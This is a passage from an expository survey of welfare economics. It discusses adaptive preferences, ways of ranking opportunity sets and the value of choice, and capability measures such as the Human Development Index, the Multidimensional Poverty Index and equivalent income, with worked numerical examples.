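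Panel surveys, which interview the same people every year, allow a more direct test because they record satisfaction before and after a misfortune. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one who had developed a long-term disability. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), also using British data, found more recovery, roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the initial loss depending on the severity of the disability. Lucas and colleagues (2004) studied unemployment among more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. Satisfaction dropped sharply when people lost their jobs and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its old level even after they found new ones.

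On this evidence, satisfaction scores understate these losses but do not hide them completely. Part of the recovery may reflect real improvement in people's lives, because people who become disabled learn new ways of doing things. The panels also provide little evidence about Sen's and Nussbaum's cases. The people surveyed lived in rich countries and could remember better times, whereas a person born into servitude has no earlier, higher level of satisfaction to compare with.

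### Informed and autonomous preferences

Welfarists can accept the evidence and reply that they never meant to count every preference. Blackorby and colleagues answer Sen's point about the underdog by pairing welfarism with accounts of well-being such as Griffin's and Sumner's. Griffin counts the desires people would have if they appreciated the true nature of what they desire, while Sumner requires people's satisfaction with life to be informed and autonomous. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier proposed using a person's "true" preferences, those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

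To correct his preference, the fox needs only to learn that the grapes are sweet. Information may also be enough for people who do not know that their water is making them ill. The servant has no false beliefs of this kind. She knows how long she works and that other people have days off. If her contentment is to count for less, it must be because she did not form it autonomously.

Everyone's upbringing affects what they want. A servant may learn not to expect leisure, while her employer's son learns to expect a career, and neither chooses these lessons. An evaluator who discounts only the servant's preferences might justify this by saying that she had too few options when she formed them. But the son also lacked options, since nobody let him consider becoming a shepherd. To explain why the servant's missing options matter more, the evaluator has to say that rest and schooling are more important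 than a chance to keep sheep. This is a judgement about what is good for people, of the kind Nussbaum makes openly in her list of capabilities.

A welfarist can address some adaptive preferences without an account of what people ought to want. Correcting false beliefs does not require such an account, and neither does Colburn's test. An evaluator can also offer the missing option and see whether people take it. If the servant takes a paid day off as soon as she can have one, her earlier contentment was no evidence that she did not value rest. This test is less reliable when habits take years to change, or when she reasonably suspects that her employer will punish her for accepting.

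The offer may also change the person. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that what someone adaptively prefers can become good for them once they have changed, even if it would have been bad for them before. A woman of sixty who has built her life around a role she never chose might now get less from schooling than from that role. Her preferences at twenty and at sixty could conflict even if both were fully informed, so a rule to follow informed preferences would not determine which one to use.

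The correction therefore works for people with false beliefs and for those who would change their minds once they had a real alternative. If someone understands a real alternative and still refuses it, a welfarist who wants to avoid judgements about the good has to accept her view of what is good for her. Nussbaum can still say that this person lacks something important, but that means telling a competent adult that she is wrong about her own life.

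### Sensible choices under constraint

Critics think people apply the concept of adaptive preferences too quickly. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that many women who go along with harmful customs are making reasonable bargains. A woman may let her husband and sons eat first because she will depend on them in old age, even if she badly wants more food. Her choice reflects poor options, and an observer who attributes it to a lack of autonomy has misunderstood her. Donald Bruckner defends many preferences that really have changed. He thinks it can be rational to act on a preference shaped by the available options, and he uses the person's own appraisal of such preferences to identify the worthy ones. His test works for the woman who learned to enjoy walking, but less well for people whose standards of appraisal have adapted along with their wants.

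Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes objects that the dismissal assumes what it needs to prove, because nobody can classify the testimony as a symptom of deprivation without first knowing that disability makes life worse. She is right that calling the testimony "adaptive" adds no evidence. Ada might value her life in a wheelchair and still be worse off because the buses have steps. An evaluator can believe her and also count the steps as a deprivation, because there is independent evidence for it.

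Khader and Terlazzo both want to keep the concept. Khader applies it to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that developed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably change in better ones. She wants development workers to identify these preferences by talking to the people concerned. Terlazzo sets requirements for people's options instead of their preferences. On this view, a woman's preference for staying at home may be adaptive if she had no other choice, but not if she could have worked. This avoids calling the preference itself foolish, though somebody still has to decide which options people need.

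A different challenge is that some people do not think about their own welfare at all. Observers reported that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in such societies. Sen replied that women's perceptions vary within these societies and change with politics and paid work. He added that the attitude of putting the family first keeps the division of food unequal, and that hunger and disease harm a woman whether or not she thinks about her own interests.

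### Discounting a preference and overriding it

Judging that people are deprived is different from deciding what to do to them. Sen's distinction between agency and well-being helps separate the two. *Reasoning about Development* (Wells 2013) illustrates it with Gandhi's 1932 fast against the treatment of untouchables. An observer can record that Gandhi was badly nourished, and that this harmed his well-being, without concluding that anyone should have fed him by force.

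In the same way, an official can discount Ada's contentment when judging whether she is deprived, and then provide a bus without overriding anyone, because she is free to ignore it. Forbidding her to stay at home would override her, and would need a much stronger argument than providing the bus does. The case for compulsion is better when a parent's adapted preferences decide what happens to a child, for example when a mother who never went to school sees no reason to send her daughter.

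The separation is harder to maintain when money is short. If the town spends 30 units on Ada's transport and she would rather have had the cash, it has put its judgement before hers, even though she can refuse the ride. It could let her choose between the two, but if she has stopped caring about going out, she will take the cash and stay at home. The town might reasonably pay for a few months of transport first, so that she can find out what she has been missing. If she still prefers the money after that, the town seems to have no right to refuse her.

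## Ranking sets of options and the value of choice, from 1990

If the town lets Ada choose between transport and cash, she has more options than if it provides only one of them, but it is not obvious how much the extra option is worth. Sen's capability approach raises this question generally, because a capability is a set of options. Comparing two sets is easy if one contains the other. But suppose Ada has 50 units of money and Cleo has 35, as they would if the average person had insured for half of Ada's transport costs. Ada can get about and have up to 20 units left to spend, or stay at home and have up to 50. Cleo can have up to 35 either way. Neither set contains the other, because only Ada can have more than 35 units and only Cleo can get about and still have more than 20.

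### The best option

Economists usually value a set of options by the best option in it, because that is the one the person will choose. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, call this the indirect-utility criterion. If getting about matters a lot to both women, Cleo's set is better, because she can go out and still have 35 units instead of 20. If both would rather stay at home and have more money, Ada's set is better.

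The indirect-utility criterion gives no value to the options a person turns down. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this criterion, she is as well placed if engineering is the only career open to her as if she picks it from a wide range of attractive careers. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, had separated the intrinsic value of freedom from its instrumental role, and the criterion accounts only for the instrumental role.

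Philosophers have offered several reasons for valuing choice apart from the satisfaction it brings. Mill thought that choice makes a society more diverse and develops people's abilities. Nozick thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans. A welfarist can accept some of this. If the usual descriptions of Jill's options leave out part of what she gets from them, such as the satisfaction of having chosen her own career, the evaluator can include that part in her well-being.

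### Flexibility

An unchosen option can also be useful because people do not always know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and pick one thing from it later. Suppose Jill thinks it equally likely that she will value teaching at 10 and engineering at 6, or the other way round. Either career alone has an expected value of 8. If both stay open, she can choose once she knows which she prefers, so the pair is worth 10. On the indirect-utility criterion, by contrast, two sets together are never worth more than the better of the two.

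Kreps's theorem concerns rankings of sets that meet two conditions. A set must be at least as good as any of its subsets, and an option that adds nothing to a set must also add nothing to a larger set containing it. Anyone with such a ranking behaves as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes and valued each set by

V(A) = Σₛ max{uₛ(x) : x in A},

where each s is a possible future state of mind and uₛ is the person's utility in that state, already weighted by its probability. The ranking does not reveal the probabilities themselves, because halving one of them and doubling the corresponding utilities leaves V unchanged.

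This gives Jill a reason to keep the option of teaching even if she does not value choice for itself. But once she is certain that she wants to be an engineer, that option is again worth nothing.

### The counting theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) tried to measure freedom of choice without referring to preferences. They proposed three conditions for ranking finite sets:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers any choice.
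- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option they share, does not change how they compare.

They proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three. It ranks set A as offering at least as much freedom as set B if and only if A has at least as many options.

The proof first shows that sets of equal size tie. The first condition covers sets of one option. For sets of two, suppose A contains a and b, and B contains c and d. The sets {a} and {c} tie, so adding b to both makes {a, b} tie with {c, b}. The sets {b} and {d} also tie, so adding c to both makes {c, b} tie with {c, d}. A therefore ties with B by transitivity. The same steps extend the result to sets of three, and so on for any size.

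Next, the proof shows that larger sets rank higher. By the second condition, {a, b} ranks above {a}, and adding the same further options to both sets preserves this ranking, so any set ranks above a subset with one member fewer. Since that subset ranks equally with every other set of its size, the larger set ranks above all of them. Repeating the step covers larger differences in size.

If each whole number of units, starting from zero, counts as a different option, Ada has 21 ways of going out and 51 ways of staying at home, while Cleo has 36 of each. Both totals are 72, so the theorem implies that they are equally free. For infinite sets, Pattanaik and Xu later proposed conditions that permit ranking by volume. Here that means length, which is 20 + 50 for Ada and 35 + 35 for Cleo, again a tie. An evaluator who counts options would therefore give Ada only half the cost of her transport,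 because one more way of staying at home counts as much as one more way of going out.

Foster asks which of the conditions is responsible for this result. He weakens the second to require only that adding a second option not make a one-option set worse. He keeps only half of the third, so that adding an option to both sets must preserve their ranking but removing one need not. The rankings that satisfy these weaker conditions count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. If the limit is one, all sets tie. He concludes that the first condition is mainly responsible for the result, and that it is hard to defend when the evaluator knows what people prefer.

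Counting does have one advantage for anyone who wants to equalise opportunities. Intuitively, a transfer of options from someone with more to someone with fewer increases equality, as long as it does not reverse their positions. The economist Efe Ok showed that, on his formulation of such transfers, counting is the only ranking of sets that can support this idea. Barberà and colleagues consider the result pessimistic because they regard counting as too restrictive.

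### Identical trains and hopping home

Suppose a commuter can take only a red train. Adding an otherwise identical blue train gives her two options, and so does adding a bus, so under the counting rule both changes increase her freedom equally. The example is also a problem for the third condition. The first condition requires {red train} and {bus} to tie, so the third requires them to remain tied when the blue train is added to both. But most people would say that {bus, blue train} offers more choice than {red train, blue train}.

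Sen objected to the first condition. He imagined having to go home from the office either by walking normally, with hopping forbidden, or by hopping on one leg, with walking forbidden. He thought it absurd to call these situations equally free when he would never choose to hop. He also found it odd that someone choosing among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome should count as having as much freedom as someone choosing among three she considers good, excellent and superb.

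Defenders of counting can distinguish how much freedom a set offers from how valuable that freedom is. They can say that a person with three awful options has as much freedom as someone with three good ones, but benefits little from it. This position is consistent and fits some everyday uses of the word "freedom". But an evaluator who wants to know who is worse off needs a measure of how valuable each person's freedom is, which counting options does not provide.

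Garnett (2016), in *Value neutrality and the ranking of opportunity sets*, defends counting options for a different reason. He thinks a liberal who wants to remain neutral between ways of life should rank sets partly by the number of options. Anyone who replaces the number with a measure of quality has to decide which options are good, and people disagree about that. This supports giving the number some weight, but it does not explain why a second train of another colour should count as much as a bus.

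### What a reasonable person might choose

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already studied these questions in 1982, but Pattanaik and Xu were unaware of their work. Jones and Sugden took preferences into account without relying on those of the person being assessed. On their account, an option in a set is significant if some reasonable person in that person's position would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one makes no difference.

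These two principles conflict with the condition that all one-option sets tie. Suppose that every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, so {walk, hop} beats {hop}. Adding hopping to {walk} makes no difference, so {walk, hop} ties with {walk}. If {walk} and {hop} also tie, as the condition requires, then by transitivity {walk, hop} ties with {hop}, which contradicts the first ranking. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore say that some one-option sets offer more freedom than others.

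Sugden later questioned the principle about significant options. A person may have to think hard about three options if none is clearly better than the others. Adding a fourth that is obviously the best makes the choice easy, so it no longer exercises the abilities that Mill wanted people to develop. The new option makes the person better off but reduces the scope for real choice.

In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting only the options in a set that some reasonable person would consider best. This excludes awful options from any set that contains a good one, but walking and hopping still tie when each is the only option. The rule also gives a strange result for Ada and Cleo. Suppose that reasonable people disagree about whether going out with 20 units is better than staying at home with 50, but all prefer going out to staying at home with the same money. Ada then has two options that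 count, and Cleo has only one, going out with 35. The rule ranks Ada's set higher because getting about costs her so much that some reasonable people would stay at home in her position.

Their second rule also ignores any option that every reasonable person thinks is worse than something in the other set. Walking now ranks above hopping, and Ada ties with Cleo, because Cleo's 35 units make Ada's option of going out with 20 irrelevant. However, this rule can produce a cycle. Suppose the choice is between sets of holidays and there are five reasonable points of view. Three of them put Rome first, each with a different one of Nice, Lisbon and Athens second, and put skiing and sailing last. The fourth puts skiing first and sailing last, and the fifth does the reverse. Both put Rome second, followed by the other cities.

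- {Rome} beats {Nice, Lisbon, Athens}, because everyone prefers Rome to each of the others.
- {Nice, Lisbon, Athens} beats {skiing, sailing}, by three options to two.
- {skiing, sailing} beats {Rome}, by two options to one.

Foster avoids cycles by giving up completeness. On his "effective freedom" ranking, one set offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good as the other's according to every preference under consideration. With a single preference, this is the indirect-utility criterion. If every logically possible preference is under consideration, a set offers more freedom only if it contains the other. If only reasonable preferences count, walking ranks above hopping, but Ada and Cleo remain unranked as long as some reasonable people would take the 50 units and stay at home. This seems right, but it does not help a town decide how much money to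 give each of them.

All of these proposals require somebody to decide which preferences are reasonable. Jones and Sugden took the set of preferences as given. An evaluator could use the preferences that people in the society have, but then an option nobody wants, perhaps because nobody has ever had it, would be given no value.

### Measuring variety

Another way to deal with the example of the two trains is to measure how different the options are. In 2002, Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed measuring a set's diversity by adding up the weights of all the attributes that at least one of its members has, counting each attribute once.

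If being a train and being a bus each have a weight of 5, and each colour has a weight of 0.1, the red train alone scores 5.1. Adding a blue train raises the score to 5.2, while adding a red bus instead raises it to 10.1. If each option has a single attribute that no other option shares, and all the weights are equal, the formula gives the same ranking as counting the options.

*Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* connects this idea to Kreps's. It starts from a theorem about people who maximise the expected value of their best option, and uses attributes to apply it to freedom of choice. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the evaluator has to find the weights. People unsure what they will want can base the weights on how likely they are to want each thing, but a public official would have to decide how much it matters whether a commuter can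 take a bus.

Measuring diversity does not solve the problem of awful options. Hopping, crawling and walking backwards are very different ways of getting home, so a set containing all three can score higher than one containing only normal walking. An evaluator can give bad attributes little or no weight, but doing so requires the judgements of quality that counting options avoided.

### Combining preference with the number of options

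Sen thought that an assessment of a person's freedom should take account of that person's preferences. Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied ways of combining these preferences with the number of options. In the table, someone prefers x to y and y to z.

| Rule | {x} or {y, z} | {x} or {x, z} |
|---|---|---|
| Best option only | {x} | tie |
| Number of options only | {y, z} | {x, z} |
| Best option first, number breaks ties | {x} | {x, z} |
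| Number first, best option breaks ties | {y, z} | {x, z} |
| Best option and number must not disagree | unranked | {x, z} |

The third rule gives choice very little weight, despite looking like the natural compromise, because the slightest improvement in the best option outweighs any number of alternatives. It also counts z as an addition to freedom even if z is awful. The fourth rule gives choice too much weight, since it ranks two terrible options above one excellent one.

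Foster's less extreme measure scores a set by averaging the number of options in it and the number of all existing options that its best member equals or beats. Suppose A has three options and its best member equals or beats 7, while B has four and its best member equals or beats 5. A ranks higher, by 5 to 4.5. If both sets gain the same new option, which equals or beats 8, B ranks higher, by 6.5 to 6. The new option is now the best member of both sets, so their scores differ only because B has more options.

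Using preferences only where the comparison of freedom gives no ranking can also make the overall ranking intransitive. Suppose that a set offers more freedom than any smaller set it contains, and that other pairs of sets are ranked by their best options. If Jill's favourite career is engineering, {engineering, teaching} ties with both {engineering, nursing} and {engineering, nursing, law}. But the three-career set contains {engineering, nursing}, so it must rank higher, and the ties are not transitive. According to *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, supplementing freedom with preference gives a transitive ranking only if the person's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom. The strict rankings do not have this problem.

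Puppe asked which options in a set matter, rather than how many there are. He called an option essential if removing it from the set would reduce freedom, and assumed that every set has at least one essential option. If every set is as good as its essential options alone, the evaluator can ignore the other options, such as hopping when walking is available. Many different rankings satisfy Puppe's conditions, so the conditions explain what it means for an option to matter but don't determine which options do.

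None of these rules takes account of why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues give the example of someone who cannot become a football player. Many people would think this a greater loss of freedom if the cause is a state ban on black players than if it is a physical disability, but the remaining careers may be the same in both cases. Martin van Hees therefore distinguished the options that are technically feasible for a person from those that other people also permit. An evaluator can use this distinction to compare the ban with the disability, but has to know much more than which careers are available.

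### Whether people value choice, and when it becomes a burden

Formal rankings do not show how much people care about choosing. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) tested this by letting people bet on whether they or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly. If participants had cared only about expected winnings, their stated beliefs about who would succeed would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions. They did so in 64.9 per cent, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control. This is good evidence that many people will pay to have an outcome depend on themselves, but the experiment did not vary how many options they had, so it does not support ranking sets by the number of options they contain.

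The best-known evidence against large sets of options comes from a grocery shop in California, where Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted 60 per cent of passing shoppers and the smaller one 40 per cent, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display later bought a jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. About 2 in every 100 passing shoppers bought jam with the larger display, and 12 with the smaller. In another study, 74 per cent of students wrote an optional essay when they had 6 topics to choose from, and 60 per cent when they had 30.

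Later experiments often failed to find this effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants, and found an average effect of almost zero, but the results varied widely, and in some studies more options helped. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 participants to find out when large sets cause difficulty. They identified four factors: how complex the set is, how difficult the task is, how uncertain people are about their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve by looking at the options.

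Uncertainty about preferences is Kreps's reason for wanting more options, but it also makes choosing between them harder. Foster notes that the usual argument for larger sets assumes that the extra options have some value and that the burden of deciding does not cancel it out. His capped counts allow for options that add nothing beyond a certain number, but not for options that make a person worse off. The experiments suggest that extra options can make people worse off, though not that they usually do. Most of the experiments concern consumer goods, such as jam, and other minor choices in which a person who chooses nothing loses little, so they are weak evidence about choices between careers or ways of life.

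## Measuring capabilities and human development, from 1990

Governments cannot apply these rankings of option sets directly, because no statistical office records the options open to each citizen. They do have records of how long people live, how long they stay at school and what they earn. In 1990 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combined such records in the Human Development Index (HDI), which the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq devised as a rival to national income per head. Sen, who advised him, at first thought a single number too crude. Haq persuaded him that governments would keep focusing on national income unless they had another single number to replace it.

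### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index covers a long life, knowledge and a decent standard of living. It measures a long life by life expectancy at birth, and knowledge by the years of schooling a child starting school now can expect and the average years that adults have completed. It measures the standard of living by national income per head, adjusted for differences in prices.

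To put these indicators on a common scale, UNDP sets a minimum and a maximum for each, called goalposts. An indicator's score is its distance from the minimum divided by the distance between the goalposts. Income enters as a logarithm because an extra $1,000 makes more difference in a poor country than in a rich one. The table applies the goalposts UNDP adopted in 2014 to India's figures in the 2026 Human Development Report, as given in EdexLive's *India enters high human development category*.

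| Indicator | Goalposts | India, 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 to 85 years | 72.5 | 0.808 |
| Expected schooling | 0 to 18 years | 13 | 0.722 |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 to 15 years | 7.3 | 0.487 |
| Income per head | $100 to $75,000 | $10,332 | 0.701 |

The two schooling scores average 0.604. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three dimension scores, so India's is the cube root of 0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701, or 0.699. UNDP reports 0.700, and rounding in the published components can explain the difference. This small difference matters because 0.700 is the lower limit of UNDP's "high human development" category, which India entered for the first time. Iceland ranks first with 0.975 and South Sudan last with 0.410, according to Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026).

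Until 2010 UNDP used the arithmetic mean, which would give India 0.704. India's geometric mean is close to this because its scores are fairly even. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an arithmetic mean of 0.7, the same as a country with 0.7 in everything, but its geometric mean is 0.62. UNDP switched to the geometric mean because, under the old formula, a gain in one dimension offset an equal loss in another, however low the second already was.

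National averages also do not reflect distribution. Since 2010 UNDP has published a version of the index that lowers each dimension's score according to the inequality in that dimension. This adjustment reduces India's HDI by 30 per cent, to 0.490.

### What a year of life is worth

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that few readers of the new index would notice the trade-offs built into it. Any formula that combines income and life expectancy implies a rate of exchange between them. If L is life expectancy and y is income per head, a small change leaves the HDI the same when the proportional gain in (L − 20) equals the proportional loss in ln(y/100). One more year of life is therefore worth about

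y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20)

dollars of annual income per person. For India this comes to about $910. For Kuwait, which had a life expectancy of 80.4 years and an income of $56,612 in UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), it is about $5,900. In a country with an income of $700 and a life expectancy of 55, it is $39. If life expectancy there fell by a year while income grew by 10 per cent, the country's HDI would go up.

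Ravallion's figures, from the 2010 data, ran from 51 cents in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in Qatar. Much of this range reflects differences in income. As a share of income, the value of a year of life is 5.6 per cent in the $700 country, 8.8 per cent in India and 10.5 per cent in Kuwait, which looks much less troubling. Zimbabwe's value was only about 0.3 per cent of income, because its income was just above the minimum goalpost of the time and the logarithm of their ratio was close to zero. The objection is therefore most serious for the very poorest countries.

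Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, replied that the HDI is an index of capabilities and should not be read as putting a price on human life. In the index, income stands in for other capabilities, and it adds less to them as it rises. This is a fair answer to the charge that UNDP places a low value on Zimbabwean lives, but it doesn't help a health minister whose country has moved up the ranking while its life expectancy has fallen.

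Ravallion also thought the index overvalued schooling. One more year of average schooling raises India's HDI by the same amount as an extra $2,640 of income per person, a quarter of the country's income per person, whereas labour economists usually estimate that a year of school raises earnings by around a tenth. Schooling has benefits besides earnings, so this comparison does not prove that the index overvalues it. But the same year of schooling also counts as much as 2.9 years of life, and nobody at UNDP argued for that figure. It follows from the goalposts, the minimum and maximum values used to scale each component. If the minimum life expectancy were 40 instead of 20, a year of life in India would be worth about $1,470 instead of $910.

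### Counting deprivations

The HDI describes countries, so it cannot show whether the people who die young are the same people who missed school. Sabina Alkire and James Foster published a method in 2011 that starts from individuals. UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre, use it for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which dates from 2010. *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) sets out its rules.

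The evaluator checks each person against ten deprivation cut-offs. Two concern health (an undernourished household member, or the death of a child in the past five years) and two concern education (nobody in the household with six years of schooling, or a child out of school). Each of these four has a weight of 1/6. The other six concern living standards (cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets) and have a weight of 1/18 each, so health, education and living standards each count for a third. A person's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of their deprivations, and a person is poor if the score reaches the poverty cut-off of one third.

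Take four people from four households of equal size.

| Person | Household's deprivations | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Undernourishment, cooking fuel, sanitation, housing | 6/18 | Yes |
| Tariq | Undernourishment, years of schooling, school attendance, electricity | 10/18 | Yes |
| Uma | Death of a child, cooking fuel, sanitation | 5/18 | No |
| Viktor | Sanitation | 1/18 | No |

Half of them are poor, so the headcount H is 50 per cent. The average score of the two poor people, known as the intensity A, is 8/18, or 44.4 per cent. The MPI is H × A, which is 0.222. If Tariq's household also lost its clean water, the MPI would rise to 0.236 but H would stay at 50 per cent. The MPI can also rank countries differently from the headcount. Tanzania has a higher headcount than Senegal (47.2 per cent against 45.1 per cent), but Senegal has a higher intensity (50.2 per cent against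 46.9 per cent) and is slightly poorer on the MPI (0.226 against 0.221).

Because of the poverty cut-off, Uma's three deprivations don't add to the MPI. If her household also lost its electricity, all four would count, raising the MPI by 0.083. The same loss to Tariq, who is already worse off, would raise it by 0.014. A government that wanted a lower figure would do best to build a latrine for Rosa, who would then drop out of the count. OPHI reduces this problem by also publishing the share of people who are close to the cut-off (a score from 20 per cent to just below a third) and the share in severe poverty (50 per cent or more).

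According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries are poor by this measure, or 18.9 per cent. More than half of them are children, and 616 million live in sub-Saharan Africa. The number has risen for the first time since the index began. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) puts the increase at 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, of which 15.8 million came from new population estimates for 95 countries without new surveys. Only 13 countries had new surveys, so the total is weak evidence of what happened in any one year. For example, India's headcount of 16.4 per cent comes from a 2019–2021 survey, according to the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi's *Multidimensional Poverty Index*, which also reports that 5.3 per cent of Indians live on less than $3 a day.

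### Achievements and options

OPHI describes the Alkire-Foster method as grounded in Sen's capability approach, but none of the ten indicators in the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which uses the method, measures the options people have. Nutrition and school attendance are achievements, and electricity and assets are goods. A household with a bicycle and a radio is not counted as deprived in assets, even if nobody in it can ride the bicycle. Critics of such indices object that observed functionings cannot reveal capabilities, since the data do not distinguish people who are fasting from people who are starving.

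This objection matters less for the MPI because its cut-offs are so low that hardly anyone would choose to be below them, and no one chooses to lose a child. The objection is stronger at higher levels of achievement. In a rich region, low average years of schooling might mean that the schools are bad or that young people prefer to start work early.

A survey can also ask why people lack an item. Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley's 1983 survey in Britain separated people who could not afford an item from people who did not want it. This distinction identifies lack of money but not other obstacles, such as a refused visa.

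The ICECAP questionnaires, which Joanna Coast and other health economists developed to judge the wider benefits of treatment and care, ask people directly about their options. The version for adults, published in 2012, covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each one, people choose among four statements about how far they are able to have it, giving 1,024 possible sets of answers. The researchers derived the weights for these answers from a survey in which members of the British public picked the best and worst features of imaginary lives. Scores run from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability.

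The economist Paul Anand and his colleagues started from Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities. In 2005 they looked for matching questions in the British Household Panel Survey, and in 2009 they published a longer questionnaire of their own. Some of their indicators concern what people are able to do, such as whether their health limits their daily activities, while others concern what has happened to them, such as whether they have ever been assaulted.

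| Measure | Describes | Options or achievements |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index | Countries | Achievements, plus income |
| Multidimensional Poverty Index | People, from household data | Achievements, plus goods |
| ICECAP | Individuals | Options, as people report them |
| Anand's indicators | Individuals | Some of each |

People answering questionnaires about their options report only the options they can imagine. A servant who has never thought of having a day off may answer that she can do everything she wants. Some people also describe what they do instead of what they can do. Hareth Al-Janabi and colleagues found this in some answers when they asked adults to think aloud while filling in the ICECAP form, though most could report on their capabilities.

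The MPI counts everyone in a household as deprived in nutrition if one member is undernourished. Alkire and colleagues acknowledge that this does not reveal disparities within households, and say that the data required it. The index therefore cannot identify the families Sen worried about, in which the men eat first, though a questionnaire answered by each adult could in principle.

### One index or a dashboard

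Ravallion prefers a "dashboard", a set of separate indicators that are not combined. Each figure then has a plain meaning, and a health ministry can look at the one it is responsible for. In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi also recommended a dashboard for measuring social progress. A dashboard avoids the index problem that troubled Rawls, but leaves readers to weigh the indicators themselves.

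Alkire and Foster reply that separate indicators cannot show whether the same people are deprived in several ways. Suppose two towns have four people each, and there are four equally weighted deprivations. In the first town each person has a different deprivation, and in the second one person has all four. Each indicator shows 25 per cent deprived in both towns. If people count as poor when they have at least a third of the weighted deprivations, the MPI is zero in the first town and 0.25 in the second.

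This is a strong argument for looking at individuals but a weaker one for the index, because zero is a strange score for a town where everybody lacks something. A statistical office could instead publish how many people have one deprivation, how many have two and so on. The MPI does have the advantage of breaking down into its indicators. In the example of Rosa and Tariq, undernourishment accounts for 6/16 of the total, so a government can publish the index together with a dashboard of its indicators.

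### Choosing the weights

A dashboard of separate indicators leaves the weighting to whoever must choose between, say, a clinic and a school. The Multidimensional Poverty Index gives its three dimensions equal weight because Alkire and colleagues consider them roughly equal in importance. A child's death therefore counts as much as cooking with wood, sharing a toilet and having a mud floor combined, which Ravallion found hard to defend. Equal weighting is not neutral, since each indicator's weight depends on how the indicators are grouped into dimensions. According to Our World in Data, when a country's survey lacks an indicator, that indicator's weight goes to the others in the same dimension. If the survey has no data on child deaths, undernourishment has a weight of one third, and a household with one undernourished member counts as poor.

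Another approach is to derive the weights from the data, usually with a statistical technique that gives more weight to indicators that vary together. This saves officials from debating the weights, but the results have no connection with how important each indicator is. If every household in a region lacked a toilet, sanitation would not vary and would get a weight of zero. Koen Decancq and María Ana Lugo, who surveyed the methods in 2013, warned against deriving values from facts in this way.

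The third approach is to ask people. Researchers in El Salvador held discussions with poor communities about what poverty meant to them before the government designed its national index, and the ICECAP weights come from surveys of the public. This fits Sen's view that communities should set their own priorities, though surveys collect individual answers without the public discussion he had in mind.

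An evaluator can also test how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose health counts for half of the MPI, and education and living standards for a quarter each. Uma's score rises from 27.8 per cent to exactly one third, so she now counts as poor. The headcount rises from 50 to 75 per cent and the MPI from 0.222 to 0.313. For whole countries the effect is usually smaller. Alkire and María Emma Santos tried weights like these and found that most comparisons between pairs of countries came out the same. Sen's method, which accepts only the comparisons on which all reasonable weightings agree, would keep those.

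It is less reassuring for individuals. Uma may think her child's death outweighs everything else on the list, while Rosa may care most about having a dry floor. A single set of weights overrides the priorities of at least one of them, even if it averages their answers. Some economists therefore take the weights from each person's own preferences.

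## Equivalent income: respecting preferences without comparing satisfaction, since the 2000s

Rosa may care more about a dry floor than about anything else on OPHI's list. An evaluator can take account of this by asking how much income she would give up to have good housing, good health and whatever else she lacks. Subtracting this amount from her actual income gives her equivalent income. With that income, good housing, good health and so on, she would find her life as good as it is now. The weights come from her preferences, so officials do not have to choose them. Evaluators do not need to know how satisfied anyone is, so they can avoid the comparisons of satisfaction that Robbins ruled out.

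### Egalitarian equivalence

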